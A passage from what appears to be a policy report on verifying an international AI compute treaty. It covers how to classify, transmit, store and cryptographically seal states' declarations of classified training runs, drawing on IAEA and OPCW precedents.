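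It works much less well for the post-training ceiling of 10^23 FLOP. If inspectors may not ask whether the model is new, they must assume it could be an old one. The safe allowance then falls to a tenth of what it would otherwise be, and 500 chips would use it up in just over two days.

The treaty body would also have to add up separate absences. A training run can stop, save a checkpoint and resume weeks later, so two 23-day periods could together produce a single run of 2×10^24 FLOP. Paragraph 14 is a partial model because it requires a state to report the total of all its unsafeguarded material. A cap like the one in the 1968 rules would miss this case, since it limits only how much is outside safeguards at any one time and the two periods never overlap. An AI clause could instead require a running total of unmonitored chip-days, with an annual ceiling. A patient ministry could still spread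 one run over several years, although its chips and methods would become outdated in the meantime.

### Why counting the chips is not enough

Nuclear safeguards depend mainly on accounting for material. Under paragraph 30 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's technical conclusion for each area of a plant is a figure for the material unaccounted for, with its limits of accuracy. Inspectors can in principle compare the mass and composition of used submarine fuel with what was loaded, and removing part of the fuel would leave a shortfall.

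Chips are more like the reactor than the fuel. All 500 would come back in the same condition whether they had trained a lawful sonar model or a forbidden one. The run uses up time and electricity and produces a file. The ministry could copy the 80 gigabytes of weights to a second site without leaving any shortfall for inspectors to find.

This also weakens the rules on exports and on return to civil use. Unlike a state that exports unsafeguarded uranium, a navy that sends its model to an ally still has the model. If the navy later passed a copy to a civilian fisheries agency, an AI version of paragraph 14 might bring the copy back under ordinary rules, but the treaty body would have to rely on someone to report the transfer.

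Submarine fuel also differs because a state that diverted it would still have to process the uranium and build a weapon, which gives others some time to notice. A ministry that broke the training limits would do so on the same chips, in the same hall, during the weeks when inspectors had agreed not to look, and it would have the finished model by the time the chips returned.

The treaty body could recover part of the lost assurance by suspending only some of its monitoring. For instance, electricity meters outside the hall could keep running without exposing the data. They would help enforce a compute limit, but the treaty body would still have only the ministry's word on which methods it used and whether the model was new.

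Speed is a more practical obstacle. Brazil and Australia have had years for their talks because the submarines are years away, but the example run lasts 29 days. An AI treaty would need standing terms that states had agreed in advance, so that the ministry had to fill in only the number of chips and the dates.

The precedent is also limited because INFCIRC/153 is a model for states without nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and China all operate nuclear-powered submarines, and none of them has to make a paragraph 14 arrangement for its own fleet. Under a moratorium, however, the United States and China would be among the countries most likely to have classified runs to declare.

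## Marking each item with a level of secrecy

Before a state declares a classified run, its officials will have marked the details under their own secrecy law. The treaty body would still need its own markings, because its staff have to know how carefully to handle each item, and national labels don't reliably match from one country to another.

### National levels

American officials use three levels, which the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) defines by the harm they could reasonably expect from a leak. Leaking a Confidential item would damage national security, leaking a Secret item would damage it seriously, and leaking a Top Secret item would do it "exceptionally grave damage". Whoever classifies the information must be able to identify or describe the damage. The information must also concern one of eight subjects, which include military operations, intelligence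 methods and technology related to national security, so the ministry's sonar work would qualify. An official in significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one.

American officials who classify information must also set a date or event on which the classification ends, by default after ten years and normally after no more than 25. The main exceptions protect human intelligence sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. The order was still in force in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, by the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the system.

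The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 puts information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons in its own category, called Restricted Data. The information belongs to that category from the moment someone produces it, without any official having to classify it.

China's three levels, from highest to lowest, are Top Secret, Highly Secret and Secret. A 2024 revision of its secrecy law added a broad extra category of "work secrets". Britain uses Top Secret, Secret and Official. "Secret" is the lowest of the three Chinese levels but the middle one in the United States and Britain, so a clerk at the treaty body who relied on the English word would treat them as equal.

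### Laws on showing secrets to inspectors

An official who shows classified papers to a foreigner without authority usually commits a crime, so a state needs a domestic rule that permits the disclosure. The United States has such a rule for nuclear inspections, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 95.36 Access by representatives of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. It requires a licensed company to show classified information to an IAEA representative if the commission has authorised that person in writing and the information is relevant to the visit or inspection. Any document the representative takes away must carry a special release marking, and the company must keep a record of it for five years.

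The regulation does not authorise access to Restricted Data. It also requires companies to withhold classified material from participants in other international agreements, unless a specific agreement provides for access. An AI treaty would therefore need its own clause before its inspectors could see classified material at a nuclear fuel company. The armed forces and intelligence agencies would need separate rules, because the commission doesn't license them. Negotiators would also have to address Restricted Data explicitly. Otherwise, inspectors might have access to every other kind of military secret but not to the data for a weapons laboratory's training run on warhead designs.

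A companion regulation, the NRC's *§ 75.13 Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, lets a company ask for particularly sensitive safeguards information to stay in the United States. The company has to identify the document, or the relevant part of it, and give full reasons. If the NRC agrees, it picks a place where the IAEA can still examine the information. Where the safeguards agreements allow, the NRC can also withhold information from the IAEA.

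An AI treaty could copy the duty to give reasons. A ministry that had to justify keeping its training data in the country, even if only to another part of its own government, might be less inclined to withhold information out of habit.

### The OPCW's three levels

The Chemical Weapons Convention required the OPCW to set up a classification system with clear criteria. Part V of the OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality (2017) bases the level on the damage that disclosure could do to a state, a company, a person, the Convention or the OPCW, and on the "particular or selective advantage" it could give someone, as when one chemical company learns another's production figures.

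| Level | Test for unauthorised disclosure | Examples in the policy |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Would be prejudicial to the Convention, or to a state, company or person | Routine confidential letters, general reports on verification |
| OPCW Protected | May cause them substantial damage | Inspection reports, unpublished production technology |
| OPCW Highly Protected | Would cause them serious damage | Chemical samples, site plans, customer lists |

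The prefix "OPCW" prevents confusion with national labels. For example, OPCW Restricted is the organisation's lowest level, while Restricted Data in the United States includes some of the country's most closely guarded secrets.

The tests leave a lot to judgement. "Substantial" and "serious" mean nearly the same thing, so the line between the top two levels depends largely on whether damage *would* or only *may* follow. All three tests mention only damage, so officials have to work out how a selective advantage should affect the level. The policy also lists states' declarations as an example under every level, depending on how sensitive the state considers them, so a government can't use the examples to choose a level for its declaration.

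An item's level determines how strongly the organisation protects it. Access depends instead on a person's task, and some information must go to every member state even if it is Highly Protected.

### Who sets the level, and for how long

The state that supplies information sets its secrecy level. The OPCW (2008) calls this the state's "ultimate authority" in guidance for the national offices that prepare declarations. If a state sends unmarked information that looks confidential, the Director-General assigns a provisional level and promptly consults the state.

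A stricter default applies during inspections. If a state shows an inspector sensitive information without marking it, the inspector must treat it as Highly Protected unless the state specifies otherwise. This makes sense because an inspector who overhears something in a control room can't wait for a ruling from headquarters.

The author of a Secretariat document proposes its level, and the Director-General decides. If an analyst at the treaty body worked out the utilisation figure that the ministry had withheld for the example run, the analyst's note would be the treaty body's own document. Under the OPCW's rules, the analyst would have to take account of the levels of the source figures when proposing a level for the note. Any figure copied from the declaration would keep the level the ministry had given it.

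A marking lasts indefinitely unless the state sets a time limit. The OPCW must change the level if the state asks it to. Other governments that hold the information, and senior staff who use it, may request a lower level if they have a clear operational need, but the OPCW can lower it only with the originator's written consent. Removing the marking also requires written consent, and publishing the information after that requires a separate approval.

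Unlimited duration fits poorly with the Convention, under which the classification system should ensure the "justified durability" of secrecy. It also conflicts with American practice, because a US document could lose its classification at home after ten years but remain Highly Protected in The Hague until the US government approved its release in writing.

### The IAEA's markings

The IAEA has disclosed less about its system and does not seem to have published a scale of levels like the OPCW's. Under its 1968 rules, staff may share confidential information only with the Director-General and with colleagues whom the Director-General has authorised because of their safeguards duties. In a 1997 statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, the agency announced that it was updating its protection of industrial and other secrets.

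The visible markings on papers for the IAEA's Board control circulation and don't indicate how much harm a leak would do. The agency's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2014* (2015), an annual account of the inspectors' work, has the labels "Restricted Distribution" and "For official use only" on its cover. Its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), which concerns how the agency plans safeguards for each state, has the same labels.

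The agency also separates what it can publish from what it can't. With the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019), the Board was asked to release only the opening statement and the background and summary. But a label works only as long as the people holding the document respect it, and copies of all three papers are on a public blog, Arms Control Law.

### Marking the example run

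Suppose an AI treaty adopted the OPCW's three tests. The ministry could mark the example run as follows.

| Item | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, given as "the government" | None | Identifies no agency |
| Number format (16-bit) | None | Common engineering practice |
| Total of 5×10^23 FLOP | Restricted | Gives rivals a rough idea of the model's ambition |
| 500 H100-equivalents | Restricted | Shows speed without naming a supplier |
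| Statement that the model is new | Restricted | Rules out one design route and little else |
| Start and end dates | Protected | May show what prompted the project |
| Site location | Protected | May help an attacker |
| Parameters and tokens, if declared | Protected | May suggest what equipment the model will run on |
| Purpose, if declared | Highly Protected | Would tell a rival that someone had recorded its submarine |
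| Serial numbers, code, data, weights | Kept at the site | Most damaging if copied |

The last row follows an OPCW practice for highly sensitive papers that stay at an inspected plant. The Secretariat doesn't classify these papers, but inspectors must protect what they see at least as carefully as Highly Protected material.

The site's location is a borderline case for the top level, which requires that disclosure would cause serious damage. Disclosing the location might cause such damage, but only if an enemy struck the site. A floor plan is a clearer case, because the OPCW gives site plans as an example of Highly Protected information.

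The markings also have to account for what an intruder could calculate from stolen fields. Suppose an intruder steals only the Restricted fields. Dividing 5×10^23 FLOP by the peak speed of 500 H100s gives 11.7 days of work at full speed. At an assumed utilisation of 30% to 50%, the run would have lasted between 23 and 39 days. The intruder would therefore know roughly how long the run took but not when it began. Marking the dates Protected would still be useful, because the start date might connect the run to a passing submarine.

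If the ministry marked the parameter count Protected but the token count only Restricted, the same intruder could calculate the parameter count from the token count and the FLOP total. When a reader could calculate a secret from a field and other less protected fields, that field needs at least the same level as the secret.

The complete declaration is more sensitive than most of its parts, because the site, dates and chips together might suggest that the work involves sonar. American officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something new, but Part V of the OPCW policy has no such express rule for what states submit. If the ministry put everything in one document, the whole document would have to be Highly Protected.

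The American order offers a way to avoid this problem. Officials must show which portions of a document are classified and at what level, and where practicable they put a small classified portion in a separate addendum. The ministry could likewise file the FLOP total, chips and number format on one sheet, the site and dates on another, and the purpose on a third. An analyst checking the compute limit would need only the first two sheets.

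### The same field in two countries

Two countries can apply the same test correctly and mark the same figure at different levels. For example, one country's armed forces might have 100,000 H100-equivalents and another's 500, and both might declare a run on 500. For the first country, the figure describes half a percent of its military computing, so Restricted is enough. For the second, it reveals all of its military computing capacity, and the ministry could justify Highly Protected if a hostile neighbour could plan around that.

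The chip type could also need a higher level in a state that depends on smuggled hardware, which could lose its supply.

Such differences are a problem because a marking itself reveals information. If nearly every state marks its chip count Restricted and one chooses Highly Protected, readers will wonder why. American officials may leave details out of a marking if those details would reveal further secrets, but leaving out the level would confuse everyone who handles the document. A treaty could set a minimum level for each field. If the minimum for chip counts were Protected, fewer states would need to stand out by choosing a higher level, but the treaty body would have to guard many harmless figures more closely than necessary.

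National systems also differ in how many levels they have above "serious damage". The OPCW uses this phrase to define its top level, Highly Protected, but the United States uses it to define Secret, which sits below Top Secret. OPCW members should protect the organisation's information at least as well as comparable national information. If American officials chose the comparable level by matching the wording, they would handle a Highly Protected declaration from China as Secret, even if China considered the contents Top Secret. An AI treaty would need an agreed table of equivalent levels.

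### Why states would mark too much

An official who marks a document too low may be blamed for a leak, while the treaty body does most of the extra work of handling one marked too high. OPCW rules do little to discourage over-marking. A state may consider the needs of verification when it decides what is confidential, but it doesn't have to, and Part V doesn't require it to give reasons or say when the marking will end.

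The top level also adds less protection than a state might expect. According to the OPCW guidance, staff strictly control even "unclassified" submissions, and no information from a member becomes public without that member's consent. A higher marking adds stricter handling, but people who need the information for their work can still read it.

The stricter handling can still slow verification. At the OPCW, access to Highly Protected information requires a written authorisation in each case. Suppose an AI treaty body received 200 declarations a year and needed five analysts to check each one. It would have to write 1,000 authorisations if states marked everything Highly Protected, but only 200 if they marked just the statement of purpose that way and one analyst read each statement. A few days of paperwork would matter for a 29-day run waiting for approval.

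Marked records also accumulate. The American order created a centre to clear a backlog of more than 400 million pages of classified records at least 25 years old, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. In November 2026, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* described a system to help the US defence department manage its "growing volume of classified material". The Public Interest Declassification Board's *PIDB CY2025 Report to Congress* (2026) lists structural reform of classified information management among the board's main concerns. A treaty body would have far fewer pages, but under the OPCW's default its markings would never expire.

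End dates would help if they differed by field. If the computing needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds a year, training a model as capable as the ministry's would take only about 6×10^21 FLOP after four years, which is below the draft's reporting threshold. The FLOP total would then reveal little of military value. The purpose could remain sensitive for as long as the recorded submarine was in service, perhaps 30 years. The ministry could set end dates of four years for the total and 30 for the purpose, with a right to renew either if it gave a reason.

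Deserno, Sengsavang and colleagues (2017) studied the policies of 17 international organisations and recommend something similar in *Checklist for Developing or Revising Policies for Managing Security Classified Information Assets*. Their checklist covers systematic downgrading after a set time and appeals against a refusal to downgrade, and their proposed label includes a date on which the information becomes eligible for a lower level. The OPCW's Director-General may ask states from time to time to declassify old records, but Part V provides no appeal if a state refuses.

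### Whether a marking can hide a violation

OPCW policy forbids a state to use a confidentiality marking to conceal non-compliance, and a marking does not excuse it from demonstrating compliance. But nobody at the OPCW can enforce this ban by changing the marking. The Director-General can't lower the level a state has chosen, and a government that suspects concealment can only request a change. The commission that settles confidentiality disputes deals with breaches of confidentiality rather than excessive markings.

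The policy's definition of information includes material that is "incorrect, false or inaccurate", so staff who discovered a lie in a Highly Protected declaration still could not lower its marking without the written consent of whoever submitted it.

The ban still has some effect, because a state may not use an item's marking to withhold it from people who need it. The Director-General has the final say on who needs to know and can give a Highly Protected item to any analyst whose task requires it. If a state is questioned about its compliance and refuses to show the evidence, it has failed to demonstrate compliance, however the evidence is marked.

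A cheating ministry would gain more by claiming that evidence was irrelevant, because OPCW inspectors may not record unrelated material. Suppose the ministry's "new" model is really an old open model with further training, and an inspector notices a copy of the old weights on a disk. The ministry could say that the file belonged to another project. If the inspector believed this, they would not record the best evidence of a violation. An AI treaty could reduce this risk by listing what always counts as relevant, such as starting weights and earlier checkpoints.

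In the United States, the Obama administration's order similarly forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment. Anyone authorised to hold the information may challenge its classification before an impartial official or panel, without fear of retribution, and may appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2018) reported hundreds of challenges in one year, of which 8% succeeded. The successful challenges show that some markings fail independent review, but the 8% figure doesn't measure how much material is over-marked, because people mostly challenge what already looks wrong to them and most of the challenges came from a few agencies.

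Governments are very unlikely to let an international panel overrule their secrecy markings. But an AI treaty body might have leverage that the OPCW lacks. Under the 2025 draft agreement, the example run could not start without approval, so the treaty body could withhold approval until the ministry gave a reason for each Highly Protected marking. Inspectors from a rival country could abuse this power by demanding more and more detail until they learned what the model was for. To limit what they learned, the treaty could have the ministry choose its reasons from a fixed list, much as American officials must cite one of the eight subjects in the order.

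## Storing declarations and limiting which staff see them

After marking its declaration, the ministry has to get it safely to the treaty body. Until 2014, the OPCW authorised only one route for classified papers. Officials in the capital sent them by diplomatic pouch to their delegation in The Hague, which handed them to the Secretariat, the OPCW's permanent staff. The OPCW's *Secure Information Exchange (SIX)* (2014), a note announcing an electronic alternative, reported that a significant number of declarations still arrived late and that governments often blamed the difficulty of delivering them. Occasionally, someone sent confidential material by ordinary post or plain email instead, so a slow official route may tempt people to use a less safe one.

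### Sending a declaration electronically

The electronic alternative, called SIX, is a portal for encrypted files. Under the 2014 terms, a state names up to two users. Each user has a public key and a private key. Anyone can encrypt a file for the user with the public key, but only the private key, which the user keeps, can decrypt it.

The state also gives the OPCW a fingerprint of each public key (a short code computed from the key) on a form sent through diplomatic channels, so the electronic system still relies on diplomats for its first step. If an intruder substituted a different public key to read the state's messages, that key's fingerprint would not match the one on the form.

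SIX logs every action and notifies the sender when the recipient downloads a file. A declaration counts as filed when the state uploads it, and the state does not miss its deadline if the system fails. A similar time stamp would be useful under a moratorium because it would establish when the wait for approval began.

Only 69 of the OPCW's 193 member states had registered for SIX as of April 2026, according to its *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026). By then, the OPCW had received 72 annual declarations on the previous year's activities, 42 of them through SIX. States may still use the older route, as the OPCW (2025) confirmed when it amended the terms to let the Secretariat send more of its own documents electronically.

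Each state also chooses the highest level of secrecy it will accept through SIX. An AI treaty could let the ministry make a similar choice for each sheet of its declaration. The ministry might upload the sheet with the FLOP total and send the statement of purpose by hand. An eavesdropper can record an encrypted file today and keep it until someone finds a way to break the encryption. This matters much more for a statement of purpose that may stay sensitive for 30 years than for a FLOP total that will be out of date in four.

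### Registering, copying and destroying files

The OPCW's registry records when a state's information arrived and which official supplied it. The unit that receives a document then checks its marking. Melono (2024) says in *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* that the organisation began to label even unclassified material "OPCW OFFICIAL" in 2024. An unlabelled document should now stand out as a mistake.

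Files about particular sites carry codes, so that a person who finds one cannot tell directly which plant it describes. The policy requires this only as far as effective verification allows. An AI treaty body could likewise file the example run under a random number, but the contents might still reveal the site. If the chip register listed only one site with 500 H100s, anyone with both documents could match the run to that site.

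Giving every declaration a new random number would also stop a thief from linking one ministry's runs and seeing how fast its programme was growing. But the treaty body might need to link them too, for instance to add up the chip-days the ministry had spent outside monitoring. One or two people could keep the list that matches numbers to sites and give the analysts only the totals.

Copying creates more files to protect. At the OPCW, staff normally need a senior colleague's recorded consent to copy a Highly Protected document, and they number each copy. Notes based on a secret document also need protection, and Part VI of the policy requires their author to initially classify them at least as high as the most sensitive source.

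The OPCW keeps electronic secrets on a classified network. It controls physical access to the servers, supervises repairs and separates the files of different users. Staff who destroy material must register the destruction and follow witness procedures.

Electronic files are harder to destroy than paper because copies survive in backups and on old machines. In November 2012, hackers published contact details of experts who worked with the IAEA. The agency said the details came from an old server it had already shut down.

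An AI treaty body could keep different fields of a declaration for different lengths of time. It would need the FLOP total and the statement that the model was new for as long as anyone might train the model further. The statement of purpose might matter only while officials were deciding whether to grant an exemption. They could then destroy that statement in front of someone from the ministry, but nobody could later use it to show that the ministry had lied.

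### Who may open a file

Every job description at the OPCW specifies how much confidential information its holder needs, and senior rank alone gives no right to see any of it. Only certain senior managers can give their staff access. For Protected and Highly Protected files, they must refer to the person's particular duties, and they must also put each permission for Highly Protected files in writing.

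Employees sign secrecy agreements, and their record of protecting information counts in performance reviews. The organisation logs who opened each item and when. Outside experts must also sign a secrecy agreement and get authorisation from the Director-General or a senior delegate, and the Secretariat must tell the state concerned.

The Secretariat also keeps a register of employees who regularly handle each state's confidential information. It must give the state at least 30 days' notice before adding someone, which is enough time to check the name against the state's own intelligence files. The clause gives the state no veto, whereas the abandoned biological weapons protocol would have allowed objections. Separate rules allow states to object to named inspectors.

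The thirty-day notice period is longer than the example run, so if the treaty body proposed a new analyst on the day training began, the ministry would finish the run before the analyst could open the file. The body would therefore need a standing pool of analysts whose names it had already sent to every state likely to have classified runs. It could then assign a few of them to each declaration without starting a new notice period.

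### What the auditors found

The OPCW's Office of Internal Oversight audits the confidentiality rules separately from the units that apply them. Its *Annual Report of the Office of Internal Oversight* (2020) describes three such audits from the previous year. One examined access controls and logging between January 2018 and June 2019 on the Security Critical Network, which holds confidential information. It made nine main recommendations, four of them critical. Another examined how a group of inspectors handled confidential information and made six recommendations, one of them critical.

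The published summary does not describe the weaknesses, which is sensible because a description would help an intruder. As a result, outsiders cannot tell whether the critical findings concerned missing paperwork or gaps that could let an intruder in.

The Secretariat was slow to fix the problems. By the end of 2019, it had carried out 137 of the 240 recommendations the office had issued since 2014, which covered all subjects, not only confidentiality. The Director-General said that some of the rest depended on resources or wider changes. The office had eight posts, and the director's had been vacant for eight months. The OPCW (2024) reported that the audits were still going on in 2022.

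A treaty body for AI would probably need a larger audit staff, because its most valuable records would be small and easy to copy. Member states might want to do the auditing themselves, but access logs are also secret. If five analysts opened one country's file in the same week, a government that saw the log could guess that the country was under suspicion.

### The IAEA's shorter rule

The IAEA took a different approach when states negotiated the Model Additional Protocol in 1996 and 1997. The protocol gives IAEA inspectors more information and access than INFCIRC/153 does. According to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010), the first draft had no confidentiality clause. Japan pointed out that the Chemical Weapons Convention had a whole annex on confidentiality and asked for a proper mechanism. The IAEA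 Secretariat agreed to add detail but wanted to keep the practical measures out of the protocol because they would need constant updating.

The result was Article 15, which requires the agency to maintain "a stringent regime" for protecting confidential information. It must set out principles and measures for handling this information, conditions of employment, and procedures for breaches. The Board must approve the regime and review it periodically. South Korea had also proposed an independent commission of a few states to monitor the regime, but the final text does not include one.

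The Secretariat described its arrangements in a February 1997 paper, GOV/2897. The Board generally endorsed them in March but asked for a further paper considering members' suggestions. The Secretariat submitted one that November and reported on the regime again in 1998, 1999 and 2002.

The OPCW's rules are easier for outsiders to examine because its policy sets out the 30-day notice requirement, the logging and the separate audits. But the policy also supports the IAEA Secretariat's point about updating, because even after a 2017 revision it still provides for sending secrets by "telefacsimile". An AI treaty could put states' rights, such as notice and auditing, in the main text and leave technical measures to directives that staff can change quickly.

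Rosenthal and colleagues knew of no case in which the IAEA had broken its duty of confidentiality under INFCIRC/153. That is encouraging, although successful spying would not have become public.

### Employees from rival countries

A government that hires someone for secret work can check police records, bank debts and foreign contacts. An international body has no police or intelligence service of its own, so it depends on what applicants and governments tell it. The OPCW policy requires staff of the highest "efficiency, competence and integrity", but integrity is hard to judge from an application.

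International bodies also deliberately recruit from many countries. In 2019 the OPCW's auditors recommended finding candidates from as many parts of the world as possible. States are more likely to trust an inspectorate that employs their citizens, but those citizens may feel loyal to rival governments. If the treaty body asked a candidate's own government to vet them, that government could confirm the candidate's loyalty to it, which is what a rival would worry about.

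An inspector from a rival country might later return to a government job at home. The treaty body could not avoid this risk by excluding rivals, because the 2025 draft agreement relies on American and Chinese inspectors to approve runs. IAEA staff take an oath of service, but Brazil pointed out during the 1996 talks that it would be difficult to prosecute inspectors who broke confidentiality after leaving the agency.

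Controls on copying help less with an AI declaration than with the plans of a chemical plant. An analyst would need a camera to steal a complicated process diagram, but could easily remember "500 chips, 29 days, sonar". Requiring two people of different nationalities to open the file together would prevent photographs, but either of them could still repeat its contents at home.

Splitting the declaration into separate sheets would limit access further, because the analyst who checks the compute limit would never see the training run's purpose. States could agree in advance on a few people from third countries to read the statements of purpose. These readers would be obvious targets for bribery or pressure, so the treaty body would have to replace them periodically, and each replacement would add to the number of people who know old secrets.

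### How the number of readers changes the risk

Suppose each reader has the same probability p of leaking a declaration in a given year, independently of the others. (Here p refers to one person, not to the overall chance of a leak in the ministry's earlier comparison.) All n readers keep the secret with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each reader has a 0.1% chance of leaking the file within a year, the chance of at least one leak in that year is about 2% with 20 readers and 18% with 200. The 0.1% figure is an assumption. The OPCW's *Institution Background* puts its staff at about 500. If a body of that size let everyone read the file, the chance would be about 39%.

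The expected damage from a leak is about nine times as large with 200 readers as with 20. A state that would have declared the example run to 20 people might therefore prefer to hide it if 200 would see the declaration.

The risk also grows with time. Suppose 20 analysts read the declaration when it arrives, and each is as likely to leak it after they leave as before. Over 20 years, the chance of a leak is 33%. If new people instead fill all 20 posts every five years, and each newcomer reads the old file, 80 people will have read it and the chance rises to 63%. Closing old files to new staff would therefore be worthwhile even if the treaty body never destroyed those files.

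If too few analysts could read a declaration, they would be more likely to miss false statements in it. If each had a 30% chance of noticing a particular lie, two analysts would catch it 51% of the time and five would catch it 83% of the time. Five readers would together have only a 0.5% chance of leaking the file in a year. Going from five to 20 would raise detection to almost 100% in this calculation, but people with the same training tend to miss the same things, so the real gain would be smaller.

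The formula also gives every reader the same chance of leaking, which is unrealistic if a government has planted one of them. Suppose one of 200 employees is an agent with a 50% chance of passing on any file they can open. If all 200 can read the declaration, the chance of a leak in a year is 59%. If the treaty body picks 20 readers at random, the chance falls to 7%. But people who work with secret files are seldom picked at random, and an agent would apply for a job handling them. The treaty body should therefore draw the readers for each declaration by lot from its pool of analysts.

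### Break-ins and offline storage

Outsiders can steal declarations without help from the staff allowed to read them. In April 2018, Dutch intelligence caught four Russian military intelligence officers in a hotel car park beside the OPCW's headquarters, with equipment in their hire car for breaking into its wireless network. The OPCW was then working on the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England. The Netherlands expelled the four men and made the case public that October. Dutch officials said the men had also planned to travel to Spiez in Switzerland, where a laboratory analyses samples for the OPCW.

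The plan to visit Spiez suggests that an inspectorate's partners need protection too. Eleven laboratories used SIX in April 2026. An AI treaty body might send logs or chips to outside specialists, and each specialist would be another target for intruders.

A break-in at the archive would expose the declaration no matter how few people were allowed to read it. If we again assume a figure, this time a 2% yearly chance of a break-in, the total chance of a leak is about 4% with 20 readers and 2.5% with five. With five readers, most of the risk comes from break-ins, so the treaty body would gain more from better computer security than from shortening the list further.

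The yearly chance of a break-in also depends on how often intruders try. If each attempt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, 200 attempts a year would give roughly the 2% assumed above, and 1,000 would give almost 10%. Tools that made attacks cheaper, such as AI agents, could therefore raise the yearly risk by making attempts more frequent, even if each attempt was no more likely to succeed.

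The safest course would be to keep classified declarations on computers with no connection to any outside network. Staff could download an encrypted declaration on a separate computer and transfer it on a single-use disc. Outsiders could then not reach the archive over the internet or through a wireless connection from nearby, but a dishonest employee could still get into it. Inspectors abroad would have to take paper copies or work without the file.

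The treaty body might hardly need a computer to store the declarations. If it received 200 a year, each on three sheets, they would fill 600 sheets and fit in a safe. The chip register would be harder to keep on paper because it would be much longer and states would keep updating it. Analysts would need to search it by machine, so an isolated computer would be more useful for the register than for the declarations.

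## Sealing a declaration so that the treaty body need not read it

The treaty body could hold a classified declaration without reading it, so its analysts could not leak the contents. The ministry could not change the declaration after filing it, and would open it, in whole or in part, only after an event specified in the treaty.

The simplest way to seal a declaration is to put it in an envelope and lock it in a safe, but both sides would have to trust whoever guarded it. A guard could open and reseal the envelope, and a ministry caught in a lie could claim that someone had swapped the paper. Cryptography can deal with both problems. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) reports that Richard Garwin, an American physicist, proposed using it as early as 1990 for declarations of NATO and Soviet forces in Europe.

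### Hash commitments step by step

A hash function is a published procedure that turns a text of any length into a short code. One standard function, SHA3-256, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same code, but changing one digit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the code, or to find two texts with the same code.

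To seal the chip count for the example run, the ministry would take four steps:

1. It writes the entry, "500 H100-equivalents", and adds a long random number.
2. It hashes the two together and sends only the resulting code to the treaty body before training starts.
3. It keeps the entry and the random number in its own safe.
4. To open the seal, it hands over both. The treaty body hashes them again and checks that the result matches the code on file.

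The random number is there to prevent guessing. Suppose everyone knows that the ministry has between 1 and 1,000 chips. If it hashed the chip count alone, a rival could hash every number from 1 to 1,000 and see which code matched, which would take an ordinary laptop well under a second. A hash of the chip type alone would be even easier to guess, because there are perhaps a few dozen plausible types.

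Hashing several fields together doesn't protect much against guessing. With 1,000 possible chip counts, 365 start dates, 100 FLOP totals and two number formats, there are only 73 million combinations. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) warns about this kind of guessing and assumes, as a worst case, an attacker whose specialised chip computes 200 trillion hashes a second. That chip would try all 73 million combinations in less than a millionth of a second. A 256-bit random number has about 10^77 possible values, far too many for the attacker to try.

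Each entry needs its own random number. If the ministry used the same one throughout, opening the chip count would reveal that number, and a rival could then guess the other entries.

### Opening one entry and keeping the rest sealed

A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, lets the ministry open some parts of a declaration and keep the rest sealed. If it hashed the complete declaration as a single text, it could open only all of it or none. Suppose the declaration has four entries: FLOP total, chip count, dates and purpose. The ministry hashes each entry with its own random number, which gives four codes. It joins the codes for the FLOP total and the chip count and hashes them into one code, then does the same with the codes for the dates and the purpose. It then joins the two resulting codes, hashes them into a top code, and files only that code.

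To open the FLOP total, the ministry gives the treaty body that entry and its random number, the code for the chip count, and the joint code for the dates and purpose. The body can then recalculate the top code and compare it with the one on file. It learns the FLOP total but nothing about the other three entries. The method also works for large files, since opening one entry out of a million takes only 20 extra codes.

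A ministry could seal the records of the training run in the same way. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI training, has the trainer publish only the top codes for the starting model, the data and the checkpoints. A random draw later decides which stretches of training the trainer must open. Because the codes are fixed before the draw, the trainer can't tidy up only the stretches the auditors will see.

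Suppose the ministry divided the example run into 100 stretches and faked ten of them. If auditors could recognise a fake, they would find at least one 27% of the time by opening three stretches, and about 90% of the time by opening 20. If the ministry faked only one stretch, auditors who opened 20 would still miss it 80% of the time.

### The nuclear escrow proposal

The most developed plan for sealing a treaty declaration concerns North Korea. The United States wanted a complete list of the country's nuclear sites, but North Korea had reason to fear that the list would be used to pick targets if talks collapsed. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes that North Korea commit to the whole list at the start and reveal it site by site as negotiations advance. An earlier paper, *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear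 Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017), explores the same approach for warhead stocks.

The plan divides a map of North Korea into 151,200 points, each covering roughly a square mile. Each point has an entry in a hash tree recording whether there is a site there. Only 100 to 200 sites are expected, but outsiders can't count them because the empty entries are sealed too. North Korean diplomats could bring the code at the top of the tree to the talks on a piece of paper.

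Each site's entry has two layers. The outer layer gives the type of facility, its coordinates and its status, along with a hash of the inner layer, which lists warheads, missiles and nuclear material. North Korea could reveal the outer layer first and the inner one just before an inspection. Each entry also includes a random number from the inspectors, which proves that North Korea created the entry after receiving the number.

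North Korea would freeze production and agree not to move anything between sites. Inspectors would then visit the sites one at a time and compare what they found with the opened entries. If the United States suspected another location, it would supply the coordinates, and North Korea would have to open the entry for that point. Inspectors would visit later if the entry recorded a site, and a special inspection would follow if it recorded none. North Korea couldn't add an omitted site after learning where the Americans were looking, so it would have a reason to list everything from the start.

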